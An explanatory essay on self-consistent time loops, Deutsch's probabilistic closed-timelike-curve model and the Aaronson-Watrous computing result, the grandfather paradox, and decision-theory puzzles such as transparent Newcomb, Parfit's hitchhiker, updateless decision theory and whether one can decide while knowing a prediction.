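Suppose the paper reads "397 × 455". The product is 180,635, not 181,429, so Harry would write "397 × 457". But he writes on the same sheet he found, and it can't have both pairs on it. If the paper reads "397 × 457", the product is 181,429, so Harry copies the numbers and the history is consistent. A search could involve multiplying up to 201,601 pairs of odd numbers, but Harry would have to multiply only one pair.

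Harry thinks that the only stable loop is one in which the paper contains the two prime factors, but even if he follows the rule, "1 × 181,429" is also stable, because he checks only the product. That loop would tell him nothing he didn't know. "457 × 397" is stable too, but it would still give him the prime factors.

Instead, the paper Harry finds reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in slightly shaky handwriting. He is so frightened that he copies the message in the same shaky handwriting and gives up experimenting with time. His response function covered the warning even though his rule did not, because the function includes what he would do on finding anything.

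He could have resolved to write "101 × 101" in reply to any other message, which would have made the warning inconsistent as long as he kept his resolution. But a more frightening message might have made him break it, or he might have fainted or lost the Time-Turner. Everything that happens during the hour has to be consistent, including events he had not planned for.

Later that day, Harry wonders how this loop was selected from a "rather large space of possibilities". The answer would depend on how loops come about. If they arose by repeated correction, starting with a blank sheet, the paper would read "397 × 457" after 66,631 passes, and the warning would never appear. In the novel, however, the events of the hour happen only once, with no earlier passes to correct.

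Gwern's essay *Timecrimes* makes a similar point about the 2007 film of that name. A man runs from a masked attacker into a laboratory, hides in a time machine, emerges earlier the same day, and becomes the attacker. The loop is consistent, but no ordinary version of the day could have developed into it, because without the attacker he would never have gone near the laboratory.

### Loops with probabilities

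Harry asks his classmate to check the multiplication because he isn't sure what a mistake would do to him or the universe. If the product were wrong, there might be no stable pair among those he has in mind. His rule would lead from each pair to the next, then to a blank sheet, and back to "101 × 101". In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a model in which even this loop has a consistent solution. Aaronson and Watrous (2008) explain in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* that a trip round the loop only has to leave the probability of every state unchanged, so the loop need not contain one definite state.

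The simplest case is a loop that flips a bit, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Neither value is a fixed point. But if the bit is 1 with probability q before the flip, it is 1 with probability 1 − q afterwards, and the two are equal if

q = 1 − q, so q = ½

Similarly, a time traveller who sets out to kill her grandfather is born with probability ½, so she goes back to kill him with probability ½, which means she is born with probability ½. In Harry's loop, if the product is wrong and no pair is stable, the blank sheet and each of the 201,601 pairs could be equally likely.

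Aaronson and Watrous note that a consistent distribution always exists in this model, whether the loop is quantum or follows ordinary probability. A device in the loop can respond to the bit it receives but not to the probability of that bit, so it can't make the probabilities jump like some voters can cause a jump when a poll crosses 50%.

The model doesn't make a single history consistent, because a bit that arrives as 0 still leaves as 1. The probability of ½ therefore can't just describe our ignorance about one history. Deutsch believed that there are many parallel histories, and that a traveller who leaves one arrives in another.

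A computer could exploit such a loop much as Harry tried to. Suppose it receives a number, returns the same number if it solves some problem, and otherwise returns the next number, going back to 0 after the largest. If the problem has a solution, only solutions can have nonzero probability, so the computer receives one without searching for it.

Aaronson and Watrous proved that with such a loop, ordinary and quantum computers could both efficiently solve all the problems in a class called PSPACE, and no others. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the time needed grows exponentially. One example is deciding whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n × n Go board.

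To show that the loop is powerful enough, they put one step of a long computation inside it. The loop carries a description of the machine's current state, along with one extra bit for the answer. A circuit then acts on them:

- If the machine has not finished, the circuit performs the next step and leaves the answer bit alone.
- If the machine has finished, the circuit sets the bit to the machine's answer and returns the machine to its starting state.

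The only cycle runs through every step of the computation with the correct answer in the bit. A wrong answer can't persist, because the circuit corrects it when the machine finishes. So in the only consistent distribution, every step is equally likely and the bit holds the correct answer with probability 1, and the user can read the answer from the bit.

They also showed that the loop can do no more than this. To simulate a classical loop that carries p bits, an ordinary computer can apply the circuit 2ᵖ times, which always ends on a cycle and takes little memory. The quantum case needs a harder argument, in which the computer finds the fixed point using fast methods from linear algebra.

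The result depends on the probabilities. If the loop had to contain one definite state, as in Harry's world, finding that state would be a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

Aaronson and Watrous also require an algorithm to give the right answer under every consistent distribution, and their loop contains only the circuit. Harry is part of his own loop and can get scared, so the loop could produce something other than the right answer.

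### Where did the note come from?

The paper from which Harry copied the warning is the same sheet he wrote it on, so nobody composed it. David Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) discusses a similar loop, in which a time traveller tells his younger self how to build a time machine, and knows how only because his older self once told him. Each event in the loop has a cause elsewhere in the loop, but Lewis says there is "simply no answer" to the question of where the information came from. Lewis finds this strange but not impossible, since most people already accept that at least one thing, such as the Big Bang, God, or the decay of a tritium atom, has no cause.

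Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel: 50 Years Later*, adds that the question is ambiguous. If it is about when the information first appears in history, the answer is when the older traveller arrives. If it is about the first stage in the information's own timeline, there isn't one, because each telling depends on another, and a series with no beginning does not need something to start it.

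Another puzzle is why the information is any good. Rennick quotes a philosopher who thinks the only possible answer is coincidence. This seems too strong for Lewis's loop. If the plans had been nonsense, the younger man could not have built the machine and gone back to deliver them, so only plans that work can form such a loop. This explains why the plans work if there is a loop, but not why there is a loop at all. A history in which nobody ever builds a time machine would be just as consistent.

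Rennick suggests that self-fulfilling prophecies may be less disturbing, because a belief that comes from nowhere seems less uncanny than an object that does. In one example, Joakim puts on a black kimono because an oracle has texted him that he will, and she knows this because he wears it. If she had texted "purple", he might have worn purple, and nothing in his character explains why she texted "black". Similarly, Rennick's game-show contestant Billy takes one box because a predictor who has seen the future tells him that he will.

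### Why does the time traveller keep failing?

In Lewis's story, Tim hates his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. Tim travels back to 1920, buys a rifle, practises for months, and waits in a rented room in 1921 as Grandfather walks towards him. Tim is a good shot and only twenty yards away, so it seems that he can kill Grandfather. But it also seems that he can't, because Grandfather lived until 1957.

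Lewis replies that "can" means possible given certain facts, and that the context determines which facts count. He says that he can speak Finnish in the sense that he, unlike an ape, has the right kind of larynx, but that he can't in the sense that he doesn't know the language. Similarly, Tim can kill Grandfather given his rifle, his skill and the clear view, but he can't if we also count the fact that Grandfather was alive in 1957. The two claims about Tim don't contradict each other because they take different facts into account.

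Tim will therefore fail, and Lewis says he will fail "for some commonplace reason". He may hear a noise, miss, or lose his nerve. Many philosophers have read this as Lewis's answer to the charge that time travel would lead to contradictions. Smith argues that Lewis's point was instead that someone who fails because of an ordinary accident was still able to succeed. But the remark does suggest an answer to the charge, because no contradiction occurs if an ordinary accident always intervenes.

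A long series of accidents is harder to believe in than a single one. In *Against the Standard Solution to the Grandfather Paradox*, Yael Loewenstein imagines a woman who travels back to kill her infant self. She is an expert in two martial arts and has a sword, a dagger and a loaded gun. However she attacks the baby, something has to go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* describes how Paul Horwich turned such cases into an argument against time travel. If people kept trying to kill their younger selves, they would keep slipping on banana peels, with nothing to connect the attempts with the peels. When two kinds of event regularly occur together, one usually causes the other or they have a common cause. We almost never see long runs of unconnected coincidences, so Horwich concludes that time travel is extremely unlikely.

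Smith made two objections in 1997. He argued that time travel alone does not imply such coincidences, and that stories containing them start from a very unlikely assumption. He also argued that our experience can't tell us how often such coincidences would occur if there were time travellers, because as far as we know we have never met any. Futility Closet's *Time and Chance* (2014) gives the example of a machine invented a century from now that can go back only 50 years, so nothing that has happened so far would be evidence about it. Phil Dowe, in *The Coincidences of Time Travel*, rejects Smith's first objection but accepts the second.

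Other philosophers are more concerned with what explains the failures than with how likely they are. Each accident has an ordinary cause, but it seems mysterious that there is always an accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sam Baron and Mark Colyvan answer that logic explains this, since Tim's success would be a contradiction. Smith denies that there is anything to explain, because "Tim kills the grandfather who survived" does not describe a possible event. These answers explain why Tim fails, but not why he misses instead of changing his mind, or why he made the trip at all.

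### Assuming that no paradox occurs

In the online post *Time Travel, AI and Transparent Newcomb*, John Wentworth proposes a way to work out what would happen instead. If time travel is possible and something unknown prevents paradoxes, we can take our ordinary probabilities and rule out every history that contains a paradox. Anything that would lead to a time machine then becomes less likely, and anything that would prevent one becomes more likely. Wentworth concludes that people who try to build something that would pursue time travel, such as a powerful AI, should expect things to go mysteriously wrong, or mysteriously well if they design it to prevent time travel.

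The relay shows how this works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the engineer will connect it to a Predictor, and that such relays fail one time in a thousand. There are three possibilities:

| | Ordinary probability | After ruling out the paradox |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't connect it | 50% | 99.9% |
| She connects it and it fails | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| She connects it and it works | 49.95% | 0% |

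If she connects the relay, it is certain to fail. But most likely she never connects it, perhaps because she is called away or loses interest. Making the relay more reliable only makes it less likely that she will ever use it. Improbable events before the experiment now take the place of the banana peel.

A commenter objected that Wentworth was treating the universe as "a mysterious agency we can trick or bargain with". Wentworth's calculation doesn't need an agency, but it assumes that ruling out paradoxical histories leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. According to another comment, general relativity can't represent a paradox, because a particle would have to both be and not be in the same place. If so, the theory needs no mechanism to prevent paradoxes, but it also supplies no probabilities for Wentworth to adjust. Smith's second objection to Horwich applies here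 too, since how often relays fail in a world without time machines may not be a good guide to how often they would fail in a world with them.

Deutsch's model gives a different answer for the same relay. Suppose a broken relay leaves the button alone, and let q be the probability of a flash. Then q = 0.999 × (1 − q), so q is just under 50%. The relay still works 99.9% of the time, and the engineer is still 50% likely to connect it. The loop can be consistent without any failure because it does not have to contain one definite history.

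Wentworth and Deutsch both avoid contradiction, but they disagree about whether the relay will work and whether the engineer is likely to try it. A consistent story shows that events could happen that way, but not that everyone who tries to defy a prediction will slip, lose their nerve, or copy out a warning, because other plots are consistent too. To know what would happen to the next person who tried, we would need a law that determines which consistent histories occur and how often, and an author can leave that law unstated.

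## What does a perfect predictor predict about a situation it will never allow?

A predictor can forecast what someone would do in a situation and, because of that forecast, prevent the situation from arising. This happens in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. The agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses, so she knows what the predictor forecast. A perfect predictor will never show a full box to someone who would then take both boxes. But it seems to need to know what she would do with a full box before it can decide not to show her one.

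*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) describes an early version in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the other $1,000. Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* discusses a version with two transparent boxes.

### How the predictor fills the box

The agent's policy must now specify what she does if the box is full and what she does if it is empty. A full box reveals a prediction that she will take one box, and an empty box reveals a prediction that she will take both. Her four possible policies are therefore the four response functions for a yes/no prediction.

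Each policy's payoff depends on the predictor's rule. One natural rule is that the prediction must match what actually happens, so the box holds the million if and only if she takes that box alone. Drescher's rule is that the predictor fills the box if and only if she would take it alone if she saw it full.

| Policy | If she sees a full box | If she sees an empty box | Prediction must match what happens | Drescher's rule |
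|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one box | one box | Full, $1,000,000 | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | both | both | Empty, $1,000 | Empty, $1,000 |
| Conform | one box | both | Full, $1,000,000, or empty, $1,000 | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Spite | both | one box | No consistent state | Empty, $0 |

Under the matching rule, the conformer has two fixed points, so she might get either $1,000,000 or $1,000. The spiteful agent is a defier, so the predictor cannot follow the rule with her.

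Drescher's rule gives every policy a definite result, because the predictor considers only what the agent would do with a full box. If the box were full, the spiteful agent would take both it and the $1,000, so the predictor leaves it empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. This doesn't prove the predictor wrong, because the prediction didn't cover what she would do with an empty box.

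Spite can be the best policy if the predictor instead fills the box if and only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it *empty*. The conformer would then find an empty box and get $1,000. The spiteful agent would find a full one, take both, and get $1,001,000, more than anyone else. So an agent can't work out what her policy will earn just from knowing that the predictor is never wrong about her. She also has to know which of her hypothetical choices determines whether it fills the box.

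### Parfit's hitchhiker

A similar problem arises with more ordinary motives. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a large reward for a lift home, which he can pay only when they get there. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows he would break the promise, because paying would be worse for him once he is home. The stranger can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

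According to Parfit, the stranded driver can't simply decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because he can't decide to do something he knows he will not do.

In the harsher version that decision theorists now usually tell, the hitchhiker is dying of thirst and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is extremely good at reading faces. Both are perfectly selfish. Academian and Heighn's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes this version from a post called *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. Yudkowsky's entry, also called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, sets the fare at $1,000, which the hitchhiker would have to withdraw from a cash machine in town. If the driver sees that she would not pay, he leaves her to die.

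Yudkowsky points out that this has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem if she values her life at $1,000,000. Someone who would pay ends up with the equivalent of $999,000 and someone who would not ends up with nothing, the same gap as between one-boxers and two-boxers. The driver has an understandable reason for making the prediction, unlike the rich and eccentric predictor in Newcomb's problem. With these values, being someone who would pay is the better policy even if the driver reads faces correctly only slightly more than half the time.

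The hitchhiker's policy needs only one entry, because she has no decision to make if the driver leaves her behind. To find the passengers who would pay, the driver must also use something like Drescher's rule and forecast what each would do if she reached town. If he only had to forecast whether each passenger would end up paying him, he could predict "no" for everyone, leave them all in the desert, and never be wrong.

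### What would the non-payer do in town?

The forecast of whether a hitchhiker would pay in town is hard to define when the driver predicts perfectly. Suppose she never pays. The driver then never takes her to town, so assuming that she is there contradicts the rest of the story. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including both that she would refuse to pay in town and that she would pay.

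*Perfect Predictor*, an online encyclopedia entry, calls such situations "conditionally consistent". Being in town is consistent for a hitchhiker who would pay, but not for one who would refuse. The same is true of seeing a full box under Drescher's rule.

In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong considers two ways around the difficulty before proposing a third. The first is to give the driver a tiny chance of error. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up everybody if the number is 1 but is otherwise never wrong. Even if the number drawn is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1, in which case the non-payer would have reached town and refused to pay.

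Leong objects that people may treat perfect and imperfect predictors differently. For example, a hitchhiker might pay a driver whose predictions are sometimes wrong, out of gratitude for her luck, but refuse to pay one she knows is infallible. If the infallible driver based his prediction on how she would treat a slightly fallible version of himself, he would take her to town because he wrongly predicted that she would pay.

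The second suggestion is that the driver checks whether this hitchhiker's being in town would be logically coherent. If he takes only people who will pay, he can expect payment from anyone who could coherently be there. But Leong finds it unclear what would make a real person's presence somewhere incoherent. A commitment to refuse to pay in an impossible situation also seems empty, because all contradictory situations are logically equivalent, so a commitment about one would be a commitment about all of them.

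### Predicting the response to an input

Leong answers that the driver predicts how the hitchhiker would respond to an *input* that represents being in town. This input can exist even if the situation is impossible for her, because it is only a set of observations, and any decision procedure that can receive it will do something in response.

In the formal version, a hitchhiker decides in two steps:

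1. A fixed procedure takes her observations, including the rules of the problem, and returns a number. Each number labels a description of the world with her own decisions left blank. Say that 1 stands for waiting in the desert, 2 for arriving in town, and 3 for being left behind.
2. Her decision procedure d takes the number and returns an act.

For a hitchhiker who always pays, d(2) = pay, and for one who never pays, d(2) = refuse. The driver gives a hitchhiker a lift if and only if d(2) = pay. The hitchhiker who never pays can't exist in the world that the number 2 describes, but the number itself contains no contradiction, so nobody can derive from it that she would both pay and refuse.

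This also gives her commitment a meaning. "I would refuse to pay in town" means that she would refuse if she received the input for town. If a person who never pays received that input, her model of the world would imply that this could not happen, but the model might be wrong, and she would still have to act.

We can picture the driver testing the hitchhiker in a perfect replica of the town that he builds beside the road. He takes her there while she is asleep, tells her that she has arrived, and watches whether she goes to the cash machine. She has the same observations that she would have in town, but she isn't there, so he has not put her in the impossible situation.

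The answer depends on which observations the driver chooses. Leong notes that several sets of observations might lead to the same description of the world, and an agent might react differently to each. The description then has to include those details, even if they look irrelevant. A hitchhiker might pay if she arrived by day and refuse if she arrived at night, so a driver who tested her in a sunny replica could wrongly predict that she would pay. If the agent is a program with a fixed list of inputs, the driver can specify those inputs. But for a person, there may be no obvious set of observations that counts as "being in town", and the driver has to choose the ones she would really have.

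The proposal therefore makes the driver's question definite, but it doesn't show that this is the only question he could ask. He does have a practical reason to ask it, because if he gives a lift only to people whose response to the right input is "pay", everyone he rescues will pay him.

### Choosing a policy before looking

After writing the proposal, Leong realised that updateless decision theory (UDT) already used something very similar. An agent following UDT chooses a whole policy by how well she would expect it to do, given the probabilities she had before observing anything. She then does what the policy prescribes for what she observes. Her policy can include entries for observations she could never make, and a predictor can consult those entries. A non-payer never reaches town because her policy's entry for being in town is to refuse to pay.

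Under Drescher's rule, UDT recommends a policy of taking one box on seeing it full, which earns $1,000,000. What she would do with an empty box makes no difference, because she will never see one. Drescher also considered a predictor that has a 99% chance of following his rule and a 1% chance of doing the opposite, so that either kind of agent might see either kind of box. The expected payoffs are then:

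| Policy | Rule followed (99%) | Rule reversed (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Conform | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Spite | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. Drescher held that the agent should still take only one box after seeing the million. No situation in this case is impossible, since an agent who would take both boxes has a 1% chance of finding the million. So the dispute about what to do with a full box does not come only from the logical difficulty about perfect predictors.

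UDT can also require an agent to pay for a benefit that she knows she will not get. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks her for $100. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it forecast that she would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so UDT recommends it. But when the predictor asks for the money, she knows that the coin landed heads and that she has nothing to gain by paying. The hitchhiker's case is easier to accept because everyone who has to pay has already been rescued.

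Leong (2019) later reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. Leong argues that if the predictor is perfect and the agent can see the million, taking one box is the only act consistent with the facts, so the question of what she *should* do is, strictly speaking, trivial. To get a real decision problem, we have to erase some of what she knows, including the fact that the box is full. Two consistent possibilities then remain. She either sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000, or sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. The first is better, so Leong endorses one-boxing.

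Erasing the agent's decision about the boxes is not enough if she has more choices to make later. Suppose an agent who takes one box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent who takes both will later choose between nothing and $10 million. If we forget everything about how she decides, we no longer know what she would choose later, so we can't say what taking one box is worth. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

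A defender of two-boxing can object that erasing the woman's knowledge changes the question, because she wants to know what to do given that she sees a million dollars. A perfect predictor would have shown her the money only if she was going to take one box. This implies that if she takes both, the predictor was not perfect, but it doesn't give her a reason to take only one.

### Does an oracle's prediction have to hold in every world?

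To compare her options, an agent imagines worlds in which she acts differently. If a perfect predictor has told her something, she has to decide whether it must be true in all those worlds or only in the actual one. Leong discusses this in *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, using a betting problem that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had described. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and the agent must choose one of two bets:

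| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 |

Without further information, betting on the Yankees is worth 0.7 on average and betting on the Red Sox is worth −0.7. But before she bets, an oracle tells her whether she will win her bet. If she is going to win, she would rather win 2 than 1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose 1 than 2, so in both cases she should bet on the Red Sox. EDT therefore seems to recommend a bet that loses nine times out of ten.

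Leong objects that this reasoning holds the oracle's statement fixed in worlds where the oracle would not have made it. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and the oracle knows how the agent would respond to each prediction. If she would bet on the Yankees after hearing "you will win", the oracle can truthfully say it. If she would bet on the Red Sox after hearing it, the oracle would not say it. If she would also bet on the Yankees after hearing "you will lose", the oracle can truthfully say neither.

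Vladimir Nesov suggested that the prediction has to hold only in the world where the oracle delivers it, which may not be the actual world. He imagined an oracle that takes 100 units of utility from an agent for each prediction, and the agent can't refuse. Her best strategy might be to respond to every prediction in a way that would make it false. The oracle could then never deliver a correct prediction, so she would keep her 100 units. As with the non-payer who loses her life, the outcome depends on what she would do in a situation that never arises.

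Leong preferred this wording, but Nesov pointed out that it had lost part of the original idea. The agent can imagine hearing "you will win" and then making a bet that she would not actually make. The prediction has to be true of what she would really do on hearing it, but it can be false in the imagined world, even though the oracle has delivered it there too.

Until she decides, she doesn't know which of the imagined worlds that is. Nesov tentatively suggested that she assume the oracle is right in each of them, just as she already assumes that she makes a different decision in each. Leong was not strongly opposed to this as a convention for comparing options. But the convention brings back the original argument for betting on the Red Sox, so it needs a further rule about what else may differ between the imagined worlds. If she lets the announcement differ too, as UDT does, a policy of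 always betting on the Yankees does better.

The problem arises only when the prediction depends on the agent's own choice. One example from the discussion of Leong's post was an oracle that says "the taxi will arrive in one minute". The agent may as well fetch her coat, because the taxi will come whether or not she does.

Leong also thinks the argument undermines two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing relies on holding the prediction fixed while the agent considers different acts. This doesn't follow so easily, because a causal decision theorist can agree that the oracle would have given a different prediction to someone with different dispositions, and deny only that her act can affect the prediction.

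### Should the hitchhiker pay once she is in town?

CDT and EDT agree that the hitchhiker should not pay once she is in town. According to CDT, nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back in the desert, so paying only costs her $1,000. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, but it rejects paying here because she already knows she has been rescued, and paying would give her no more evidence of it. Both theories recommend taking both boxes when they are transparent, for the same reasons. Since the hitchhiker can foresee this in the desert, Yudkowsky concludes that a follower of either theory dies there.

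The main argument for paying is that people who pay survive. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that defenders of EDT can't consistently cite one-boxers' wealth in its favor, because followers of EDT tend to end up poor when the boxes are transparent. A character in Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* defends EDT by saying that she saw an empty box while her richer friend saw a full one, so they had different evidence and weren't making the same choice. She concludes that his wealth doesn't show that she chose badly. This reply is reasonable, but it resembles the one causal decision theorists give about the opaque box, that one-boxers and two-boxers had different amounts of money available.

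David Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the riches were reserved for the irrational. Yudkowsky answers in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that the predictor does not reward irrationality. He says it would be unfair to reward only people who list their options in English and choose the last one alphabetically, while giving nothing to people who choose the same option for another reason. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. Greene agrees that the predictor does not reward irrationality as such, and says that causal decision theorists should accept that rational agents end up worse off.

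Greene suggests that the two sides are running different experiments. If we hold the contents of the boxes fixed and vary the act, taking both always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory people follow and let the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends one-boxing get far more. Both results are correct. Greene prefers the second experiment because it seems odd for rationality to keep people from getting what they want. But a woman at the cash machine is choosing an act, and she may reasonably ask why an experiment on decision theories should settle what she does.

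#### Wanting to be a payer

Opponents of paying can accept that the hitchhiker should want to be someone who pays, while denying that paying is rational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* applies this distinction to Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel would like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor examines her, though she does not envy Irene's choice and would still take both boxes. A perfect predictor makes this combination impossible, but that doesn't make Irene's choice better.

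Parfit argues for the same distinction with a story about a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to go on torturing him, and the robber has no reason to stay because threats can no longer influence him. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is still there. But what the man does under the drug's influence is still irrational. So acting on a disposition may be irrational even if it is rational to acquire and keep it.

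The example shows that an act isn't always rational just because it comes from a disposition that is good to have. It doesn't show that paying is irrational, because the drug works by destroying the man's ability to reason, whereas a hitchhiker can pay calmly and explain why. The man also has a reason to keep his disposition while the robber is still in his house, but the hitchhiker has no reason to keep hers once she is in town, unless she expects to need another lift.

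In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an agent who knows about the problem in advance should bind herself to take one box if she can. He uses "binding" to mean making her future self carry out the plan automatically, without deciding anything. A rational agent might therefore end up taking one box, but he thinks she could not rationally *decide* to take it. A follower of CDT could survive the desert in this way if she can bind herself before the driver looks at her face.

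Schwarz doubts that people should bind themselves in advance to one-box in case they ever meet Newcomb's predictor. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's version, so people disposed to one-box in the ordinary problem get $1,000 and people disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. If someone will face exactly one of the two problems, the one-boxing disposition is better only if the ordinary problem is at least about as likely as the demon's.

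One reader replied that problems like Newcomb's are common in practice, because people often judge others' characters when deciding whether to trust them, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. These concerns can give them ordinary reasons to keep a promise, so everyday cooperation is weaker evidence for one-boxing than it seems. Yudkowsky likewise stipulates that the hitchhiker is perfectly selfish, because an honest person would pay anyway.

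#### If the prediction comes from a simulation

Even CDT may recommend one-boxing if the predictor works by simulating the agent. To find out what she would do with a full box, it could show one to a simulated copy who thinks she is the real agent. A woman who sees a million dollars then can't be sure that she isn't the copy. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in front of the real agent. If she cares about what the real agent receives and thinks there is a probability s that she is the copy, CDT recommends one-boxing when

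s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which holds if s is above about 0.1%. The same reasoning would lead her to pay the driver if he might be simulating her arrival in town.

This argument depends on how the predictor works. Leong points out that the predictor might forecast the hitchhiker's act by general reasoning about her, without simulating her in detail. Ekman only reads faces, so a hitchhiker who finds herself in town has no reason to think she is a copy inside his head. CDT then recommends keeping the $1,000, and Ekman can see that in the desert.

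## What should you choose when you have been told the prediction?

Hearing that you will do something is not in itself a reason to do it. Suppose a woman can take either $1 or $100, and a very reliable oracle tells her she will take the $1. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, says she should still take the $100, because the prediction changes neither what she wants nor what each choice would get her. A prediction can give her a reason to do what was predicted if she also learns something about the consequences from it. But some philosophers doubt that she can decide at all while she believes a prediction of her decision.

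### Can people predict a choice while they are making it?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that while someone is deciding whether to do something, she cannot rationally assign a probability to doing it. Philosophers call this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, other people can still predict her act, and she can predict what she will choose next week. But if the thesis is true, someone who hears a prediction of her own act has to set it aside while she decides.

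Levi argued that such probabilities would leave principles of rational choice with no options to rule out. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and red is better. If she is certain that she will choose rationally, she is also certain that she won't choose white. On Levi's view, an option isn't available to someone who is certain she won't take it. Only red is then available, so no principle is needed to rule out white.

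Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that a rational diner can doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she has no doubt, she may need time to work out which wine is better. And she is still able to order the white, however sure she is that she won't.

Hájek adds that the ban would spread to other beliefs. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the ban would also stop him from assigning a probability to her worrying. Wlodek Rabinowicz had made a related objection in 2002, that people's probabilities would have to vanish when they start deliberating and reappear when they finish.

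Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose a detective is 75% sure that the butler did it, and then she finds new evidence. While she thinks it over, she is no longer 75% sure, but she hasn't formed a new opinion yet.

They also give a deeper reason for the thesis. A woman asked whether she believes it is raining normally looks at the weather, not into her own mind, and questions about what she is about to do work the same way. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today, and then whether he expects to order toast today. The second question repeats the first, because he can answer it only by deciding. He could remember yesterday's estimate, or carry a phone that predicts his orders, but neither would make the decision for him.

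Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is about what to call a "credence" (a degree of belief) or an "agent". In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, they argue that James Joyce, who rejects the thesis, agrees with its defenders on the main point. Joyce says that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". So a guest can know that his phone predicts he will have toast, and that it is usually right, and still have to decide whether he wants toast.

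### Bob and the prediction machine

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers the weaker thesis that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and even if the agent leaves nothing to chance. Her example is Bob, a rebel. A machine predicts him with 99% accuracy when he doesn't see its forecasts. But if it shows him a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if it shows him a lower probability, he does.

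Bob is a counterpredictive agent, and no probability the machine could show him is a fixed point. Askell traces the conflict to three assumptions that can't all be true:

- **Prediction:** some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- **Rebellion:** some process always does something other than what it receives as a prediction of its own behaviour.
- **Co-implementation:** someone can build both into one system, so that the rebel receives the predictor's output.

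Someone who gives up co-implementation has to say that the researchers will never manage to show Bob an accurate machine's forecast, perhaps because the machine breaks down whenever they try. Askell objects that we often have no independent reason to expect this.

Giving up rebellion means accepting that Bob can't act against the forecast. This might be true of his own forecasts, if he can't help forming an accurate one between deciding and acting. It is much harder to believe about a forecast he reads on a screen.

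The remaining choice is to give up prediction and accept that the machine may be wrong when its forecast affects what it forecasts. Askell thinks this may not be much of a loss.

The machine was 99% accurate about people who had not seen its forecasts, so its record gives Bob little reason to think that he will comply with a forecast he has seen.

Askell also describes a case that Joyce's rule does not cover. If Bob enjoys proving forecasts wrong, a forecast that he will have toast gives him a reason to skip the toast. The forecast changes what he would get out of each option, so he isn't reasoning only from what he is likely to do.

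### Certain, but still up to you

Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that someone can be certain what she will decide and still go on to decide it. A tennis player may ask whether she will lose a match, or whether to lose it. Her opponent's skill bears on the first question, and her wish to save her strength bears on the second. She may conclude from either answer that she is going to lose, but the answers rest on different reasons, and neither can replace the other.

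Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in a woman's brain and tell her that they will make her decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but to walk intentionally she still has to decide to. She will decide because something about walking seems good to her, not because she has evidence that she will walk.

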